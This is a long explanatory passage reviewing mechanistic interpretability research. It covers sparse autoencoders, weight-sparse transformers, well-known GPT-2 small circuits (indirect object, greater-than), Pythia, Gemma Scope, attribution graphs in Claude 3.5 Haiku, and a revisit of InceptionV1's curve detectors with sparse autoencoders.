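Anthropic's January 2024 update described an even stranger case, a neuron that fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". The model used weak firing to predict a word like "was" and strong firing to predict "acy". The team concluded that it couldn't get clean neurons this way and turned to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error. That doesn't reward combining meanings in the same way.

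Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries. They looked most closely at a dictionary with 4,096 entries, eight per neuron. Some entries stopped firing during training, so the team periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

The researchers never found a single number that measured whether an autoencoder was working, so they read examples to see whether the features made sense, checked how often features fired and how accurately the autoencoder copied the activations, and ran tests on toy models. For a few features, they rated interpretability more strictly. They wrote a rule for the context a feature seemed to detect, such as text in Arabic script, and used it to score tokens. They then checked how often the context was present when the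 feature fired, how often the feature fired when the context was present, and whether the feature changed the model's predictions in a way that fit the context.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% at high activations. The feature missed some Arabic text, including the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This matters because the autoencoder's training didn't use the model's predictions, so it didn't directly favor directions that affected them in sensible ways.

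Nobody would have found this feature by inspecting neurons. Its direction had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part. Superposition can hide such a feature because a single text is rarely in both Korean and Arabic.

The researchers chose features like this one because they were easy to test. A rule for identifying text about fantasy games, for example, is much harder to write. The strict tests therefore show that the method can find clean features, but they don't show how many of the 4,096 are as clean as the Arabic one.

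### A second seed

An autoencoder might produce a neat feature that depends on accidents in one network's training. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer with the same architecture and data but a different random seed, which gave it different starting weights. They then trained a matching set of autoencoders on its activations for different tokens.

Researchers searched the second network for the feature whose activity was most similar to that of the first network's Arabic feature over about 41 million tokens. They found another Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91. If anything, the second feature was cleaner, since its weak activations included less unrelated text. Both features raised the scores of the same Arabic characters. Their effects on other tokens were much less alike, and the researchers suspected that these effects were mostly interference.

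This comparison rules out that the feature was an accident of one set of starting weights. But it is a fairly easy test of universality, because both networks had the same design and were trained on the same text, and Arabic script stands out in that text regardless of what a network does with it. A feature that only tracked the data might also match across seeds, so the evidence that the model uses this feature comes from removing it.

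Having only one layer also made success more likely. Each feature in such a model affects the output almost linearly, which makes it easier to describe features as directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this might make the results less likely to hold in deeper models. By January 2024, Anthropic had found interpretable features in a transformer with eight layers. The last layer's features resembled those of the one-layer model, while the middle layers had more abstract ones, such as one for descriptions of conflict between people. Anthropic had also found features in models with billions of parameters, some of which responded to the same concept in many languages. These were brief reports of selected examples, but they show that the one-layer model was a reasonable place to develop the method.

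Neurons may have been a better unit of analysis than they seemed in 2023. Arora, Wu and colleagues later found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. A sparse circuit can still be hard to interpret if each of its few neurons has several meanings, but the result weakens one argument for training a sparse autoencoder first.

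### Forcing the weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the idea of building a model that is easy to understand. The team included Dan Mossing, who had helped reproduce the toy model results in 2022. Anthropic had tried to keep most neurons inactive, but the OpenAI team mainly removed connections, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

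They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also mildly limited activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning program looked for the smallest set of the model's parts, or circuit, that could still do it. The program froze all the other parts at their average activations, so that they carried no information about the text. At the same level of performance on the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times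 smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to draw in full. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark. The main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this simple circuit isn't isolated.

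A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. But the average falls as the list gets longer. If each open bracket counts as 1, two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with the parts outside this circuit left in place. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

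The researchers chose these circuits partly because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy. Some concepts were spread over several parts that also did other things, and some features carried information in how strongly they fired, as the bracket signal does.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If researchers make a model sparser without making it bigger, it becomes easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the whole model bigger improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both the computing power needed and this limit as problems.

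Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. In an online discussion, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao said that having to train a new model was a downside, but the team accepted it because it made the circuits "really clean". The team would like to build a series of such models up to the level of GPT-3 and use them as model organisms, hoping that dense models contain the same kinds of circuit.

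### Do these networks show only what their makers built in?

Elhage and colleagues chose sparse, separate features for their toy model, so the model can't show that the features of language are like that. But the overlap between features emerged in training, and only when the inputs were sparse enough. The toy model therefore supports the claim that a network will probably use superposition if it has more useful features than dimensions and those features are sparse. Finding out whether real features meet these conditions requires studying ordinary networks.

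The objection is more serious for weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues found circuits with few connections in models they had forced to have few connections. A dense model might perform the same task in a messier way, with no small circuit.

Their best reply is that dense models of similar ability also had the problem with long lists. They had worked out this failure from a circuit in the sparse model, and so learned something true about networks that they had not designed to be readable. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the dense models average brackets in the same way, since a different method could also become unreliable on long lists.

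They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In the sparse model, they found the signal for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. Translating this change into the dense model made that model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently has something that corresponds to these signals, but this finding is preliminary because it rests on two tests on a four-layer model.

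Another criticism is that even the sparse model may not use the small circuits that pruning finds. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task where the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that chose the right word more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task it was based on, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten parts.

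In another test, the model had to refer back to the first of two people in a sentence with "him" or "her". Drori pruned it using only sentences with one man and one woman, where a circuit can also succeed by using the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model didn't rely on this shortcut, since it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none in those sentences. Pruning had found circuits that could do the task on the examples provided, but not in the way the full model did it.

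Drori blamed the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori had also changed the pruning method to set removed parts to zero instead of to their average, which may have made the problems worse. One commenter said similar problems arise whenever a program can remove many parts of a large network at once, because it can choose removals whose effects cancel out. The commenter recommended removing random or deliberately awkward combinations of parts, so that a circuit has to keep working whichever other parts are present.

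Another way to avoid the problem is not to prune for a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including one of Gao's coding models and one of Drori's story models, can be explained individually across everything the model was trained on. This supports the claim that sparse training makes networks easier to understand, and the evidence doesn't depend on pruning. The same study found far fewer such weights in dense models, including Pythia-70m, a small public language model, so reading weights one at a time still isn't enough to understand those models.

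## Which trained language models did researchers settle on?

Networks built for study can suggest how ordinary language models work, but someone then has to check the suggestion in a model that nobody has simplified. No single model took InceptionV1's place for this. Researchers settled on a few, each with its own attraction:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 2019 | 124 million | Small, public early, and already the subject of many papers |
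| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | Public training data and 154 saved copies of each model |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2024 | 2 to 27 billion | A large public collection of trained sparse autoencoders |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 2024 | Unpublished | A commercial product, though only Anthropic can look inside it |

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and it runs on a laptop. Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described its best-known circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They published their code in Easy-Transformer, an early version of TransformerLens, the most popular tool for studying the model.

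In this task, each sentence names two people and stops just before the indirect object. For example, if a sentence starts with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other. This averaged 3.56, so the model typically gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the other. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

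They chose the task partly because a simple method solves it: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit they found does roughly this, using 26 attention heads of seven kinds. In the order in which they act:

| Kind of head | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Word after the first "John" | First "John" | Marks that word as following "John" |
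| Induction | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where the first one was |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the same thing |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | End of the sentence | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | End | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | End | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
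| Backup name mover | End | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues introduced a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, which has no obvious answer. They then picked one head and one destination, such as the logits, and ran the model on the original sentence again. This time they gave the destination the head's output from the three-name sentence and kept the rest of the head's influence the same. If the logit difference fell, the head had been sending useful information along that path.

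The researchers worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) raised the right name's score the most, and they seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. When the researchers passed a name directly through one of these heads, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To learn why the name movers attended to "Mary", researchers used path patching on their queries and found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Without the normal signal from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The signal has two parts, the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more.

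The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they have to get its position from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When the researchers altered the position that those heads signalled, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

These induction heads pass the usual test of copying what came next in repeated random tokens, but here they act as pointers to an earlier place in the text. So a head's behaviour on random tokens doesn't fully determine what the model uses it for in a sentence.

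Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they removed all the ones they knew about, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Judging the name movers only by the effect of removing them would have made them seem unimportant.

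### How complete was the explanation?

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) that of the circuit alone, with every other head frozen at its average output on the three-name sentences.

Faithfulness requires the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads had a gap of only 0.1, which makes this result less impressive.

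Completeness is harder to satisfy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that do the same job in parallel. Either one alone would be perfectly faithful, but it would be only half of the explanation. To detect this, one can remove the same heads K from the circuit and from the whole model, and see whether both suffer equally:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every choice of K

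With 26 heads, there are about 67 million possible sets of heads to remove, so the researchers tested a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random heads or all the heads of one kind. It failed on sets found by a program that searched for the worst case, with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The heads in these sets came from several categories, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common.

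The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, there was some set of other heads such that, with those already removed, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

They also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

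The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed any one MLP layer except the first, but not when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

So the circuit describes well the main way attention heads solve this task, but it doesn't cover everything in the model that can help. Wang and colleagues defended such narrow studies by comparing them to work on model organisms in biology. Their brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, gave reason for caution, because although it also had a few heads that directly affected the answer, some of them attended to neither name.

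### Two heads can solve a simpler version

Adhikari trained a one-layer attention-only model that solved a symbolic version of this task perfectly with two heads, far fewer than the 26 that GPT-2 small uses.

The tiny model's first head attends to both names and writes approximately "right name plus wrong name". Its second head writes approximately "right name minus wrong name". When the model adds these together, the wrong name cancels out. A model with only one head couldn't do this, so it split its prediction evenly between the two names.

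This shows that the task's logic doesn't require several layers or seven kinds of head. But GPT-2 small may not use the two-head method, and deleting most of its circuit could do harm. The tiny model had a vocabulary of six names and two markers, arranged in only two patterns, which allows just 60 sequences. Every training batch contained all of them, so its perfect score doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar names. GPT-2 small has to work with 50,000 tokens and varied sentences, and it also has to predict that a name should come next.

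Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than necessary because the same parts serve many tasks. This is plausible and fits the double role of the induction heads, but the experiment doesn't test it because the tiny model was trained on only one task.

### The greater-than circuit

The second GPT-2 small circuit to become a standard example depends mostly on MLP layers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation.

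The researchers called GPT-2 small's size ideal for this kind of low-level study, but a model that small isn't good at much mathematics, so they had to design a task it could do. They scored it by taking the total probability it gave to years after the start year and subtracting the probability it gave to the other years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching with a second set of sentences in which the start year always ended in 01. A component that normally favours years above 32 will then favour any year above 01, and so make mistakes. They identified the last four MLP layers and several attention heads in the middle of the model. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 9 and 10 then make years greater than the start year more likely, and MLP layer 11 does this for roughly the next 50 years, which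 rules out implausibly long wars.

When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When the circuit received 01 and the rest of the model received the real year, the score fell to −36.6%. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found the right parts, though it concerns a single sentence template.

### Known circuits as answer keys

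Someone developing a new interpretability method can test it on a circuit that others have already described. If the method finds nothing like that circuit, something is probably wrong.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the greater-than circuit this way. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does and not just to copy its activations. For an input x, it computes

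z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

and training reduces |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ_i z_i. The transcoder can then stand in for the MLP layer, with a few active features in place of many active neurons. Within one position in the text, an earlier feature i contributes this much to a later feature j:

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Here d_i is the direction that feature i writes and e_j is the direction that feature j reads. Only z_i depends on the text. The weights fix the second factor, so a researcher can calculate how two features are connected without running the model.

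On the greater-than task, the method again picked out MLP layer 10 and the attention head that feeds it, head 1 of layer 9. Dunefsky and colleagues then used the weights to find which tokens would most activate the important features. Two-digit numbers were almost always among the top five, although only about 100 of the model's 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

They also kept only the most important features or neurons, testing each separately, and measured the score that Hanna and colleagues had used. With fewer than 24 kept, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it raised all years equally. An answer key helps catch this kind of fault, which would be hard to notice in a circuit nobody had studied before.

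The next test gave a less clear-cut result. A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea by letting each feature contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that it found relevant features without the original study's laborious experiments. Several of these features responded to text in which a larger number was about to appear.

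But some of the features didn't match the known circuit. One of the most influential promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 after a start year of 90. Another affected the output only when the start year was 11. A third promoted even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it responded just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons". The neurons that Hanna and colleagues described follow the start year much more closely.

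Goodfire suggested that the mismatch might come partly from using a single sentence to choose features, where Hanna and colleagues had used many. The transcoder could also be at fault, or the mismatch could reflect something real that the earlier study missed. The earlier findings used to check methods on GPT-2 small have known gaps, unlike the designed steps of a toy network, so a method that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

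The indirect-object circuit is also so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" it may only be remembering it, which makes the circuit a poor test of whether the agent can investigate a model for itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, down to particular heads, by referring to published work. GPT-5 credits that work to Anthropic, although it came from Redwood Research.

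### Pythia and the history of a model

OpenAI published only the final weights of GPT-2 small, so researchers can use them to study what the model does but not how it learned to do it. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built a family of models for studying how language models change during training.

The family has eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, for 16 models in all. All models within a set were trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved each model at the start, at ten points in the first 512 training steps, and then every 1,000 steps. For comparison, BLOOM came with 8 saved copies per model and GPT-Neo with 30.

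Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used the same basic design at every size, even where they expected it to hurt the small models. They also used separate matrices for reading tokens in and writing them out, because earlier research suggested that this helps interpretability. To their surprise, the models performed about as well as others of their size.

Because Pythia's data and training code are public, researchers can also rerun part of a model's training with a change, which nobody can do with GPT-2 small. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, and this reduced gender bias on the benchmark they were targeting. Researchers have since trained more Pythia models from other random seeds, which makes the family useful for testing universality too.

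The saved copies are what allowed Yin and Steinhardt to date the formation of induction heads and function vector heads.

### Gemma and its dictionaries

By 2024, many researchers wanted to work with features from sparse autoencoders, but training the autoencoders for a large model was expensive. Companies had trained the most ambitious ones on models they hadn't released. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models and published them. The autoencoders cover every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

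The project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes. Few universities could have paid for this, but anyone can download the results.

Lieberum and colleagues also changed the autoencoder so that each dictionary entry has its own threshold and outputs zero below it. The training penalty depends on how many entries are active instead of their total strength, as in the older version, so the autoencoder is less likely to understate a feature that is clearly present. They warned that researchers still had no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality.

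Researchers chose this model in large part because of its published dictionaries, which were meant to let people trace circuits in models much larger than GPT-2 small, including the circuits behind in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning.

Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes cross-layer transcoders. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team said it switched to the newer models partly because they behave in more complex ways, and it put more emphasis on versions trained for chat. It also said it had given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, so the release was more a service to other researchers than a sign of growing confidence in the method.

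### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic went furthest towards studying a model that people use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) described circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to build attribution graphs. Each graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how they affected each other and the output. It describes a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces the MLP layers and extra terms correct for its errors. It also takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. The researchers therefore treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the real model.

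In one example, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also influenced words leading up to "rabbit" in that line, such as the "like" that sets up the comparison. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

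When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the next line with "habit". The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions. In 25 other poems, they added features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

These experiments are strong evidence that the model sometimes plans a rhyme in advance, but they don't show how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

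The researchers who built the method estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate is a rough judgement of their own work, but giving one is unusual and helpful, because readers might otherwise assume that the successes were typical.

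Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic published interactive versions of the graphs, so a reader can see which texts activate a feature and question its label. But the model's weights, unlike InceptionV1's, aren't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can try another poem or suppress a different feature.

The method is easier to share. Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a podcast interview with Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen, coincided with the release of open-source tools for making such graphs with open models. Other groups can use these tools to test whether an open model plans its rhymes, but they can't use them to check Anthropic's findings about Claude.

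### Why researchers stay with old models

GPT-2 small is seven years old and far behind current models, but people still publish research on it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why the model gets some indirect-object sentences wrong, and gives comparison with earlier circuit research as one reason for choosing it. The paper reports 79.7% accuracy, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The gap probably comes from a difference in measurement, since Wang and colleagues appear to have compared only the two names, while accuracy normally requires the right name to beat every other token as well.

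Researchers replicating a study have even more reason to keep the old model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated a study of how language models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. It kept the original study's GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, added the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and ran all three through TransformerLens. This seems a good compromise, because it tests both whether the original result was sound and whether it holds in a newer model.

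Cost also matters. In the podcast interview, Ameisen pointed out that people can study some open models on a MacBook, without a cluster of 100 GPUs. Dictionaries are expensive to train but cheap to reuse. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the cost of training a cross-layer transcoder as an up-front investment that pays off over many later studies. But a dictionary trained on one model's activations doesn't fit another model, so researchers who switch models have to pay for a new one. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, roughly five times as much as for the first version. Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offers the older dictionaries for Gemma 2.

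Google DeepMind (2025) argued that some real-world safety problems arise only in larger, modern models, which is a reason to move on from smaller, older ones. Olah had made a similar argument in 2021. Laboratories also use small models to develop their methods, as Anthropic did when it worked on circuit tracing with an 18-layer model alongside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A popular model can also have peculiarities that people mistake for general facts. GPT-2 small adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so its heads can copy a position much as they copy a word. The pointers in the indirect-object circuit probably depend on this. Pythia instead encodes position by rotating the queries and keys inside each attention head, and adds no position vector to the stream. A Pythia model that solves the same task may therefore need another way to keep track of the first "John".

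## What did a return to InceptionV1 with newer methods show?

People can check a new method against InceptionV1's curve detectors, as they can against the well-known circuits in GPT-2 small. In 2024, Liv Gorton returned to the curve detectors with sparse autoencoders, which the Circuits team did not have. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* therefore tested both the autoencoders and the older research. If the autoencoders found important features that the team had missed, that would show a limitation of inspecting neurons one at a time.

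Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early layers that the Circuits team had catalogued neuron by neuron. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, choosing more active positions more often because most positions show background and barely activate the network. Training ran for about 500 passes, until each autoencoder had processed 5 billion activations. The autoencoders' dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as there were neurons.

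The first of the paper's three claims is that the autoencoders found interpretable features that nobody could see by looking at neurons. For example, one feature in the second layer detects a gradient from light to dark. The Circuits team had tried and failed to classify the neuron that contributes most to it, number 44. In the autoencoder's decomposition, this neuron helps detect brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts, and edges. In layer 3b (mixed3b in newer papers), the autoencoder split a neuron that responds to object boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle.

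### Curve detectors in the gaps

The second claim is about the ten curve neurons in layer 3b. The Circuits team had plotted how strongly each one fired for drawn curves at every orientation, and the plot had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team noticed the gaps and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, helped to fill them.

Gorton drew the same kind of curves, with a range of orientations and radii, and measured how the autoencoder's features responded. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to orientations in the gaps, where no single neuron did.

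This is better evidence than most new features get, because the stimuli were made before the autoencoder and researchers could already tell from the gaps where to look. There would be little reason to expect curve detectors at those orientations from an autoencoder that only produced tidy-looking features. This one also recovered the known detectors, which is a useful check that it wasn't just producing a different set. Bricken and colleagues had nothing comparable for their one-layer language model, and had to write their own rule for what an Arabic feature should respond to.

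The result reflects less well on the original method. The team spent thousands of hours on InceptionV1, including months on this family, but still missed some of the family's members. Nothing in Gorton's paper suggests that they were wrong about the ten neurons they studied, but they mistakenly treated those neurons as more or less the whole family, and further study of the ten would not have corrected this. They probably missed more features in families they studied for only a few minutes.

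### One neuron, two curves

The third claim is that autoencoders can split polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Gorton's main example is neuron 359 in layer 3b, one of the double curve neurons. The autoencoder mostly divided it into three features. Two each detected one of the curves, but the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this double curve feature was an artefact of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties to test this.

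A small calculation shows why raising the penalty on total strength is a sensible test. Suppose the two curves have perpendicular directions of length 1. When both curves are present, separate entries need a total strength of 2, while a single double curve entry needs only √2, or about 1.41. A higher penalty should therefore favour the double curve entry if the curves usually appear together. If they usually appear apart, the double curve entry describes either curve poorly, and a higher penalty should make the autoencoder less likely to keep using it.

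As the penalty rose, the double curve feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single curve features grew, which would be expected if the double curve feature were an artefact. Three penalties and one neuron are limited evidence, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that neuron 359 helps to represent two separate curves and that the network has no concept of a double curve.

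Gorton says that the paper presents examples and that it is only an impression that they are typical. A systematic survey would have raters judge a random sample of neurons and features without knowing which was which. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did this for a newer kind of vision model, with 640 samples per layer, and the raters found features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. This makes Gorton's impression more believable, but the evidence comes from other networks.

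### Is it the same network?

Gorton could use the old stimuli and neuron numbers only with the same network, and the PyTorch copy in the Lucent library differed slightly from the original. The copy had an error in local response normalisation, which divides each neuron's activation by an amount that grows with the activity of other neurons at the same position. InceptionV1 does this near the start, so the error changes the input to every later layer.

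This mistake is easy to miss because the copy has the same layers and neuron numbers as the original. Two people could discuss neuron 359 while looking at networks that behave differently. Gorton submitted a correction to Lucent, but later papers still need to specify which version they used. Bozoukov (2025) used Lucent in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* and didn't mention whether it included the correction.

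### Features that cross branches

From layer 3a onwards, InceptionV1's layers have four parallel branches, which look at patches of different sizes. *Branch Specialization* found in 2021 that related neurons were grouped by branch. Dynamically Typed gave the example that all 30 curve-related neurons in layer 3b are in the branch with five-by-five patches. The suggested cause was a feedback loop in training. If the first half of a branch happens to learn something useful for detecting curves, the second half becomes more likely to learn curves, which in turn leads the first half to improve at supporting curve detection.

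Gorton relied on this to save computing power by training the autoencoders for layers 3a and 3b on only one branch each. It seemed reasonable that a network would put each feature in the branch whose patch size suited it best.

After publication, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of layer 3b and found that the assumption was too strong. The most specialised features had about 80% of their positive weight on the five-by-five branch, but other features had almost none there, and many were spread across branches. Curve detectors were over-represented among the most specialised features, so the 2021 finding still holds for the neurons it was based on. The features in the original paper are also still valid, but an autoencoder trained on only one branch will miss features that depend on several, much as inspecting single neurons misses features that depend on several neurons.

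Bozoukov asked the same question about later layers, 4a to 4e, and trained autoencoders on whole layers. These autoencoders keep the 32 most active entries and set the rest to zero, so they don't need a sparsity penalty. In layer 4a, the five-by-five branch seemed to specialise in complex geometric shapes, as the 2021 article had guessed. In 4b, that branch had features for animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left or right, and by 4d and 4e many features were specific to a species or breed. Colour features in 4d tended to be in the branch with one-by-one patches.

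Bozoukov also traced a path through these layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b led to a feature for animal faces in 4c, which led to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in 4d. To find each step, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature, saw which vector in the next layer changed most, and looked for the feature that best matched that vector. This method is much less precise than reading the weights, as the Circuits team did for curves, because each step relies on an approximate match that can lead to the wrong feature.

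The evidence for specialisation is also uneven. Bozoukov counts the animal-face feature in 4c as specialised because around 40% of its norm, or length, comes from the five-by-five branch. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, so a random direction would have about an eighth of its squared length there, which is √(1/8), or about 35%, of its length. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 40% refers to length, which would make it barely more than chance, or to squared length, which would make it more than three times chance. The 80% for curve detectors in layer 3b is well above chance by either measure, since the branch has a fifth of that layer's neurons.

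Gorton has also studied layer 5b, at the end of the network. According to Bozoukov's summary, Gorton found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons there and a circuit connecting layers 5a and 5b. The Circuits team had made the least progress in the late layers, where more neurons are polysemantic, so autoencoders may be more useful there than they were for curves. In a preliminary experiment, Gorton found that most features in 5b were spread over several branches and only a small fraction were concentrated in the five-by-five branch. Both results are early, and nobody had studied 5b closely enough to provide a test as good as the gaps between curve detectors.

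### Sorting features automatically

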